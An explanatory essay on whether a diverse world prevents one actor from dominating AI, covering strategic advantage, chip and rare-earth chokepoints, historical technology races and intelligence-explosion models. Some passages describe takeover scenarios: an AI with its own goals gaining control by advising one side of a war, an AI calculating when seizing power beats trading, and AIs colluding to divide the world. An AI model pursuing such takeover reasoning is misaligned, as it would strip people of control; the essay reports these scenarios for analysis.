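# Whether global diversity prevents one actor from dominating AI, and whether control of a few countries could be enough for runaway progress

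## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies in several countries build advanced AI models, their governments treat the technology as a source of national power, and the chips that run the models come from a supply chain that crosses many borders. Economists, security analysts and AI researchers disagree about how this spread affects the balance of power, and in particular about whether one actor could get so far ahead in AI that all the others together could no longer constrain it ("single-actor domination").

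One answer, the diversity claim, is that the world is too varied for one actor to dominate AI. Many states and companies can do advanced AI work, so if one gets ahead, the rest will copy it, outspend it or combine against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues against this claim, which he paraphrases as saying that there will always be other projects only slightly weaker than the leader, and that coalitions will offset whatever edge the leader has.

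The opposing answer, called here the few-countries claim, is that advanced AI depends on particular minerals, particular engineers and a handful of countries, so an actor that gained control of the right ones might set off runaway progress and leave everyone else behind. The minerals usually mentioned first are rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, describes a similar possibility in which a country or company already at the frontier secures rare earths and semiconductor materials before others see their importance, and so makes a temporary lead permanent. The few-countries claim is much harder to establish, because it requires control of the minerals to produce the lead in the first place.

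The two claims can both be true, for example in a world where fifty capable AI developers all buy their chips from one supplier.

### Terms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly seventy times as many as GPT-3.

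An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI, so progress keeps getting faster. The word "singularity" often means the same thing. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design a better machine still. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how power might concentrate after advanced AI, quotes his argument in full. As a small example, a model might find a way to train its successor with half the compute, and the successor might then find the next saving sooner.

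Diffusion is the spread of technology from a leader to followers through trade, publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is an exploratory analysis of how an AI lead might become economic dominance. Its example of diffusion is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies.

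A bloc is a group of countries that trade and share technology with each other and act together towards outsiders. The United States and the allies that join it in restricting exports of AI chips are the obvious current example.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it goes on to dominate anyone. Kokotajlo illustrates this by imagining the whole of 1939 Germany transported back to 1910. He rates that Germany some 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player wins about nine times in ten. He adds that he is no historian, and nobody can check the number, but the example shows how a thirty-year lead in military technology might let one country defeat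 a world that outnumbers it.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton could be good or bad, and it could allow a great deal of variety below the top level. The concept is separate from decisive strategic advantage, because an actor with that advantage could decline to build a singleton, and countries could in principle build one by agreement without any of them first having the advantage.

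### A lead, an economy and the world

Arguments about AI dominance often conflate a lead in AI capability, dominance of the world economy, and control of the world, though each can occur without the next.

A lead in capability means having better AI than anyone else. A natural measure is the clock-time lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. Kokotajlo estimates that if AI made history run ten to a hundred times faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years could matter as much as a thirty-year lead did then.

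Even an enormous lead in AI might not give anyone power over others. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that all the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. She says this usually happens with new technologies, because the firm that makes the best product sells it.

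To turn a lead in AI capability into economic dominance, the leader has to deploy its AI on a large scale, which takes chips, power, factories and customers. It also has to stay ahead while it does so. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) defines a decisive economic advantage as an initial lead that reinforces itself through the economy, widening the gap in productivity and income until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. The study compares two blocs, a leader and a follower, and does not count a large gap between them if it is closing.

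The link between capability and economic dominance is also weak in the other direction. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay with the same title, stresses that rivals could match the quality of the leader's best models while the economic gap kept growing, because matching a model does not give a country the data centres to run it or the industries to use it. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about the contest over models, but only weak evidence about the contest over infrastructure.

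Controlling the world requires more than economic dominance. The dominant economy has to turn its output into military force or some equivalent leverage, other countries have to fail to stop it while they still can, and someone has to decide to use that power. Sytsma treats economic dominance as a capacity and the intention to exercise it as a separate political matter. His model tracks income, which is only a rough guide to power between states, since a country with nine-tenths of world output would still have to contend with other countries' nuclear weapons.

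The steps need not come in this order. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter each other from building superintelligence, describes a leader that first uses its AI to interfere with rivals' AI development. With that protection, it builds its economic, industrial and finally military advantage. The paper also raises the possibility that new kinds of weapons could let a leader skip much of the economic stage.

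It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an actor ever had the capacity to dominate. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, one reader suggested that the American atomic monopoly after 1945 was a decisive strategic advantage that the United States chose not to use. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would probably not have defeated it. Forecasts about AI should have wide error bars if people still disagree about that case with the archives open.

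### Two meanings of "diverse"

AI development can be called "diverse" because many actors can do the same thing, or because many countries each do one thing that all the others need. People describe both situations as a global effort, but they have nearly opposite consequences for whether one actor can dominate AI.

Suppose five countries are involved in making a product, and each has a one-in-ten chance of dropping out in any given year, independently of the others. If every country can make the whole product, supply stops only when all five drop out together, which happens in one year out of 100,000. If each country makes one necessary part, supply stops whenever any of them drops out, which happens in about four years out of ten. Adding a sixth country would make a stoppage less likely in the first case but more likely in the second.

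The diversity claim rests on the first situation, a diversity of actors. Bostrom considers this diversity valuable because when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, foreign technology can reach it, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no such neighbours. These mechanisms protect the world against one state's failure, but protection against one state's runaway success also requires the others to stay close enough behind to matter and be willing to act, and having many actors does not guarantee either condition.

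The few-countries claim rests on the second situation, a division of labour between countries. Chipmaking is the standard example. Its essential steps take place in different countries, and no country could do them all without a heavy short-term loss of output. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces this dependence to the ordinary sources of gains from trade. Countries specialise and large producers make goods more cheaply, so domestic alternatives go undeveloped and are poor substitutes when a foreign supplier turns hostile.

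A division of labour restrains an actor seeking to dominate AI as long as the countries in the supply chain remain independent, because each can refuse to supply it. The same arrangement becomes an opportunity for any actor that can bring those countries under its control, so much depends on whether one can.

### Holding an input and denying it

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that is slow to replace. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, applies the term only when one country or close coalition has a near monopoly, substitutes are unavailable in the short term, and cutting off supply would hurt the target far more than the supplier. Medical masks did not meet these conditions. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and a severe shortage followed, but within a year American factories had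 quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

Refined rare earths pass this test. The metals are not especially scarce in the earth's crust (Fortune, 2026), but they are hard to separate from each other and from the surrounding rock. China does roughly 90 percent of the refining, by Fishman's figure. This lets the Chinese government disrupt factories in other countries, but it does not supply China with advanced AI chips.

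Holding an input means being able to use it, which is different from being able to deny it to others. When a product requires a long chain of steps, an actor that controls one step can deny the product to everyone else, but needs access to every step to make it. Many chokepoints give their owners only the power to deny. Denial slows others down, but it gives an actor a lead only if that actor can keep making progress without them.

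A country that controls a chokepoint can convert one power into the other by threatening to cut off supply unless it gets something in return, perhaps the inputs it lacks. Clayton and colleagues find that this works well only when the country has close to complete control. Its leverage falls quickly as its share of supply drops from 95 percent, where the target has almost no other suppliers, to 85 percent, where it has real alternatives. They argue that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative provider has a tenth of the market.

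That result probably does not fully apply to AI. Their main case is payment systems, where a modest alternative can keep a country's essential business going. In a race for compute, quantity matters too. A country that could buy only a tenth of the chips it wanted might resist every demand and still fall far behind. Fishman makes a related distinction between coercing a rival and weakening it. A government that wants to coerce its rival should let it grow dependent and keep the threat in reserve, while one that wants to weaken its rival should cut off supply now. American policy on chip exports to China has wavered between the two approaches.

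### Who the single actor might be

Five kinds of actor come up in the literature, and they would face different obstacles.

- A state, in practice the United States or China. It can tax, conscript and regulate, but its own companies will want to sell their technology abroad, and each sale helps the technology spread.
- A bloc. Forethought considers the likeliest version to be the United States and its allies extending their existing chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The wider a bloc gets, the less it resembles a single actor, and a coalition of nearly everyone would hardly count as one.
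- A company. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than the rest of the world combined before its rivals caught up or its government stepped in. Forethought calls this unlikely but plausible, partly because a company can coordinate itself better than a country can.
- A small group inside a state, most likely after a coup. Dictators today depend on officials and soldiers who may desert them. With obedient AI in those jobs, a small group could run a country without them, and could also block the exports through which its technology would otherwise leak away.
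- An AI system acting on goals of its own. Kokotajlo gives this as a main reason for his interest in the subject, and he does not expect a human group to take over the world. Such a system would not need to begin with a country. In a comment under KatjaGrace's guide he suggested that a takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. Rivalry between states, which the diversity claim counts as a safeguard, would in that case be the system's way in.

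## Why many rival actors might prevent domination

People who expect advanced AI to remain in many hands give four main reasons: a single actor has rarely controlled nearly everything, innovations come from many places, the leader's competitors tend to be close behind, and countries that trade do better than those that cut themselves off.

### Base rates

Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among firms are all distributed very unequally, but the largest holder rarely has more than about 80 percent of the total. Without other evidence about AI, it therefore seems unlikely that one country, company or AI system will end up with nearly all the power that AI brings.

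The largest holder's share depends on how steeply size falls with rank. Suppose there are a hundred holders, the second is half the size of the first, the third is a third the size of the first, and so on. The first then holds 19 percent of the total. If size falls with the square of rank, so that the second has a quarter as much as the first, the first holds 61 percent. The first passes 80 percent only if size falls with roughly the cube of rank, which leaves the second with about an eighth as much as the first. Relying on the base rate in effect assumes that AI will not open a gap that wide.

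How well the historical base rate applies to AI depends on whether AI is more like a whole economy or a single step in production. World output is spread across many countries, but single steps are often concentrated, as with rare-earth refining, 90 percent of which is done in China. The historical figures also come mostly from periods in which leaders and followers grew at broadly similar rates, and an intelligence explosion might end that. An actor also doesn't need 80 percent of anything to dominate, since small forces have sometimes conquered much larger populations. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but people should be fairly willing to move away from it when they have specific evidence about AI.

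### Small innovations, widely shared

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason why the pattern should hold for AI. He debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because a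 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list discussion, Hanson had already applied this to a single mind. A person can share ideas within their own head far more easily than with other people. Yet one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation still comes from ideas that people share. An AI working alone would therefore need an enormous advantage in using its own ideas.

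During the debate Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. Adding competitors narrows the gap between the best and the second best, although it widens the gap between the best and the average. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on each other's inputs also narrow the gaps between competitors. Unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen them. A field with many rivals could therefore still have a runaway leader if the other conditions favoured one.

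Yudkowsky thought that AI would depend on a few crucial choices. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together are not as capable as one human. If the design of a mind matters that much, an AI that found one deep insight could use it to find the next before anyone else caught up. Hanson replied that even twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness, multiplying its power by about a million, would be nowhere near enough. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and estimated that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

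Hanson restated his case in a post called *Debating Yudkowsky*, after the two debated again live in 2011. He argued that humans outstripped chimpanzees because language and culture let them accumulate insights, which required no great advance in brain design. He added that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

Both men were arguing about hand-coded AI, but developers went on to train large neural networks instead. The evidence since then partly supports each of them. Engineers have improved their models through many small changes, as Hanson would expect, but they have also relied on one fairly simple design, the transformer, and on vastly more compute. If compute matters that much, a leader could pull away through unequal resources, which Hanson himself put at the top of his list. His argument works well against the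 idea that a small team could dominate through a secret insight, but much less well if one actor owns most of the world's AI chips.

### Runners-up close behind

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view of progress as gradual, with each invention providing a starting point for the next. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the best-known defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. So the best AI would arrive in a world already full of AI nearly as good.

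This makes it hard for one project to surprise everyone, but the earlier versions might all belong to the company that goes on to build the best one. Christiano's argument supports the diversity claim only if followers are also close behind in time. How close they need to be depends on the speed of progress, even when progress is perfectly smooth. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the follower has 71 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the follower has less than 2 percent.

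Christiano's doubts are about smaller actors such as companies. But he thinks a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

A large country would need far less relative growth than a company to match the rest of the world. A company that spends $100 billion a year controls about a thousandth of world output, so its spending would have to double about ten times relative to everyone else's. A country with a quarter of world output would need fewer than two doublings. In a fast-growing economy, a government could also use taxes to keep its budget growing along with the economy, while a company that kept its technology secret and put off making profits would find its budget shrinking relative to everyone else's.

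Instead of slowly building up its own resources, a company might gain influence over a government that already has them. That would probably still count as domination by a state, though perhaps with different people in charge. Christiano's exception matters a lot here because states and blocs are the actors best placed to gain control of minerals, factories and other countries.

### Specialisation and trade

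Hanson's remaining argument comes from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", excerpted in his book with Yudkowsky. Hanson writes that futurists keep imagining autarky, or self-sufficiency, in the form of space colonies, factories and AIs that make nearly everything they need, while real economies have become less self-sufficient. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade with the rest of the world remain far more capable. An actor that kept its AI to itself and cut its ties would lose the benefit of everyone else's work. It could still take over the world only if progress in some field of technology depended solely on its own researchers and was enough by itself to overpower everyone else.

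Yudkowsky replied that computing already looks fairly self-sufficient. Although sending information costs almost nothing, an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose chips and seldom sends hard calculations to distant specialised machines. This is a fair point about running AI, but chipmaking is about the least self-sufficient industry there is. Scale is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because a bloc of rich countries can specialise internally, and so could a very large population of AI workers. Trade restrains a leader only while the leader needs its partners, and automation might reduce that need.

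Some people go further and argue that even an actor able to conquer everyone would prefer to trade, because war is wasteful and risky. Yudkowsky counters with an imagined AI that has no concern for people and would gain 10 units of whatever it values by sharing technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success was above 1 percent. He made the numbers up, and a government whose leaders already live well might see far less to gain from conquest. But the example shows that the benefits of trade have to be weighed against those of owning everything. War also becomes less wasteful and risky when rivals are too weak to resist.

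### Technology races

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares past races for strategically important technologies, most of them between the United States and the Soviet Union. The runner-up usually succeeded a few months to a few years after the leader.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
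| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and no American orbited the earth until February 1962.

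The nuclear and space races partly support the diversity claim, because the leader always had a serious rival, but it generally had only one. The third country to test an atomic bomb was Britain in 1952, followed by France in 1960 and China in 1964. China, the third country to put a person into orbit, did not do so until 2003. When a technology needs a national effort, two countries may be near the front, with the third far behind.

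Bostrom's conclusion depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a project with even a four-month lead would probably go through the transition alone. If it takes decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. The outcome is harder to predict if the transition takes about as long as rivals usually lag behind the leader.

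### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 chess rating points below the rest of the world combined. A gap of d points gives the stronger side odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so the odds against the Axis were between five and six to one. In his example of Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910, the odds are ten to one in Germany's favour.

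His evidence is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those steamships obsolete too. Fighter planes facing planes thirty years older would be limited mainly by how much ammunition they could carry.

One objection to the chess comparison is that the German army of 1939 relied on a world economy that did not exist in 1910. It had no great reserves of fuel or munitions, and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality. German tanks might have won every battle until they ran out of petrol, or Germany might have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt the industry it needed within a year or two. Nobody can know which would have happened, but the objection does identify a real weakness in the comparison. A rating treats strength as belonging to the country alone, when a good part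 of a modern country's strength depends on its suppliers. An AI leader that lost access to foreign chip factories would have the same problem.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* offers the Gulf War as a real example of a lead of twenty to thirty years. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. These figures strongly support Kokotajlo's point about battles, but they are weaker evidence about world domination, since the winner was a coalition and it left the Iraqi government in place. In Afghanistan in 2001 the United States had a similar advantage over opponents armed largely with weapons left over from a war that had ended in 1989. American forces and their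 local allies took Kabul within weeks, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that no country got thirty years ahead of all the others. A few were always near the front, and they kept each other in check. He still put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even if progress was gradual. He later withdrew a central step in that argument, about how a project could keep its lead while the whole field sped up, but stood by the claim about thirty years.

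### Mexico, Peru, Britain and the bomb

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztecs drove his army out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city later that year. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, most of the besiegers came from Tlaxcala and other local states that had their own quarrels with the Aztecs.

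In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in November 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother. Pizarro entered the Inca capital, Cusco, a year later, helped by peoples the Incas had conquered. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

Two such conquests within fifteen years are hard to explain as luck. Mexico's diversity of actors made its conquest easier, because Cortés could recruit the enemies of the strongest one. Tlaxcala saw the Aztecs as the obvious threat and a few hundred foreigners with steel and horses as useful allies. A leader in AI could offer a similar alliance to one side of an existing rivalry. Having many rivals would protect the world only if they worried more about that leader than about each other.

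British industrialisation is a much better case for diversity. Britain had restricted the emigration of skilled workers since 1719, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorised the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a mill spinning cotton in Rhode Island, nineteen years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Britain lifted the restrictions on emigration in 1824 and most of its controls on machinery in 1843. By then several countries were industrialising, and Britain never came close to ruling them.

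Countries further behind had no such protection. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, a modest British force with steamships defeated China, then the most populous country in the world, and took Hong Kong. As Kokotajlo notes, any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. The presence of several leading countries prevented any one of them from dominating the world, but a small group of them still came to control or influence most of it.

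The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union caught up. The Soviet Union took that long even with spies inside the American bomb project. Rival nuclear powers therefore cannot explain why the United States did not use the bomb to conquer the world in those years. American restraint was part of the reason. The United States also had few bombs, only about fifty in 1948, and their power to coerce was limited. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite having no bomb of its own, and the United States responded with an airlift. This history is reassuring, but it shows only how one government behaved with a new and scarce weapon. A leader in AI could copy its best system as many times as its computers allowed, so scarcity might restrain it less.

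### Recent defenders of a world with many AIs

Some people argue that a world with many powerful AIs is likely, and others only that it would be good. Hanson still thinks it is likely. A 2023 essay of his, quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, lists the conditions for one AI to get far ahead of the rest. It would have to find a way of improving itself that was far faster than any earlier method and kept working across a very wide range of tasks and many orders of magnitude of improvement. The AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change radically along the way. Hanson thinks this combination is very unlikely. But the last two conditions concern an AI that turns on its makers, and a government could use an obedient AI to dominate others.

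A more practical argument is that AI development takes time. If training each new model takes months, an AI that improves its successors will get through only a few rounds before close rivals reach the same point. Building new chips and power stations takes even longer. This is decent evidence against one project taking over within weeks, but weaker evidence against a takeover by a leader with a large advantage in chips, who could spend years on it.

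Kokotajlo now wants AI spread widely. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very rapid AI progress, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his new proposal. The United States and China would make an agreement that eventually included every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Several companies in several countries would then reach comparable levels of capability, and no project would be allowed to build an overwhelming lead. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. The plan would hardly be needed if competition reliably produced this diversity on its own.

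The usual argument for having many AIs is that people could recover from one bad system. They could learn from it and build the next one better, and sound systems could help contain it if defence is not much harder than attack. But more systems also mean more chances that one is dangerous, and competition might push their owners to be less careful.

Yudkowsky raised a different worry in his exchange with Hanson. Even if no AI pulled ahead of the others, the AIs together might pull ahead of humanity, and they could then agree to divide the world among themselves. Hanson answered that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace with one another, and would find it hard to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. His answer is more plausible if people still own much of what the AIs want to trade for than if they own very little, since human societies have often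 kept property law working well for insiders while taking land from everyone else.

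## How AI progress could speed itself up, and what each feedback loop needs

AI progress could speed itself up through several feedback loops. Four come up most often, listed here by how much of the physical world they need:

- AI improves AI software, which runs on chips that already exist.
- AI designs better chips for existing factories to make.
- AI and robots build more chip factories.
- AI and robots expand industry as a whole, including the mines, power stations and machine shops that supply everything else.

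In 2025, researchers at Forethought used the first three loops to distinguish three types of intelligence explosion. The first runs on software alone, the second adds better chip designs, and the third also adds more chip production. The researchers called rapid growth of industry as a whole an "industrial explosion". These distinctions matter for the claim that controlling a few countries could be enough, because an actor that can get far enough on software alone does not need other countries' minerals.

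### Better software on the same chips

A software improvement gets more capability out of the same chips, such as through a better training method, better data or more efficient code. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research, which in effect enlarges a developer's research staff. The larger staff then produces better AI, which enlarges the staff again. A developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

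AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power to run as current models do.

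More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as the software gets better.

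Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and absorbing the constant, gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

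| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | λ = 0.8, β = 1 (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 7.9 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.1 months | 9.1 months |
| Ten doublings in total | about 20 months | about 10 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds about 20 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good on a particular date. Computation has physical limits, so r would have to fall below 1 before then, and nobody knows how much the software could improve first. When r is 0.8, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

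The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is also 2, but the doublings take about 38 months in total instead of 20. So even someone who accepts the whole model can't predict when an intelligence explosion would happen from a published estimate of r alone.

The number of chips matters too, because it determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. Suppose two developers start with equally good software and one has twice as many chips. With λ = 1, the larger developer completes each doubling in half the time, so if the smaller one is on the 20-month path in the table, the larger one is on a 10-month path. After ten months the smaller developer's software would be four times as good as at the start, while the larger developer's would have reached the physical limits. A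 loop that needs no new chips can therefore still favour whoever already has the most, although copying, which this example ignores, could close much of the gap.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the best recent estimates of r in 2025, using historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

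Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now. The calculation assumes full automation, no shortage of compute or data, and a constant r.

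These estimates of r are probably too high. Developers' computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from having more chips. The transformer design, for example, gives large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer such improvements.

Other omissions might make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also count a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones, although a thousand mediocre researchers might never find what one brilliant one would. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which could bias the result either way.

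A more basic problem is that the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, while the step from A to R is clearest for the efficiency of running them. Economists have also mostly tested such equations on research efforts that grow by a few percent a year. Even with millions of AI researchers, some problems would have to be solved one after another, and adding researchers wouldn't help much with those. The evidence makes acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but it doesn't rule out an r below 1.

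### Do experiments need more chips?

The simple equation includes only the thinking part of research, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. Without more chips, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If labour and compute contribute equally to research, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, research output rises about 270-fold with an elasticity of 2 but doesn't quite double with an elasticity of 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much the other grows.

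Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity by fitting two versions of the model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, compute and labour came out as substitutes, which supports the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In the other version, which accounts for the size of the best models at the time, they came out as complements, which counts against it.

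The disagreement is over whether results from small experiments apply to large models. If they do, researchers can use efficiency gains to run more useful experiments on the same chips. If each useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, efficiency gains don't help, because developers also use them to make the largest run more ambitious. The number of useful experiments then stays the same while the number of researchers grows very quickly. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion is probably impossible in the second case, but that nobody yet knows whether that case is the true one. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at such predictions, but some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones.

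Later work has done more to clarify the problem than to settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute for experiments from the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains the next model. A shortage of any of these, or of human labour for tasks that AI can't do, could weaken the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on those human tasks. In its model, better technology lets the same chips supply more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so extra AI researchers achieve little when an important human task is the bottleneck. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't settle the dispute between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications.

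Two findings from OpenAI provide a little evidence about how scarce compute is. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves). That suggests these researchers value a given percentage of compute somewhat more than the same percentage of colleagues. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to experiments with them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers working on other models soon took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Both findings are consistent with OpenAI having more ideas than it has chips to test them, but neither shows how far extra thinking could replace experiments.

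Training time and limited data could also slow the loop. A large training run can take three months or more, although developers can improve the model repeatedly afterward. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research also provides quick feedback, but biology often requires slow physical experiments. A leader's AI might therefore become very good at AI research well before it was equally good at designing medicines or weapons.

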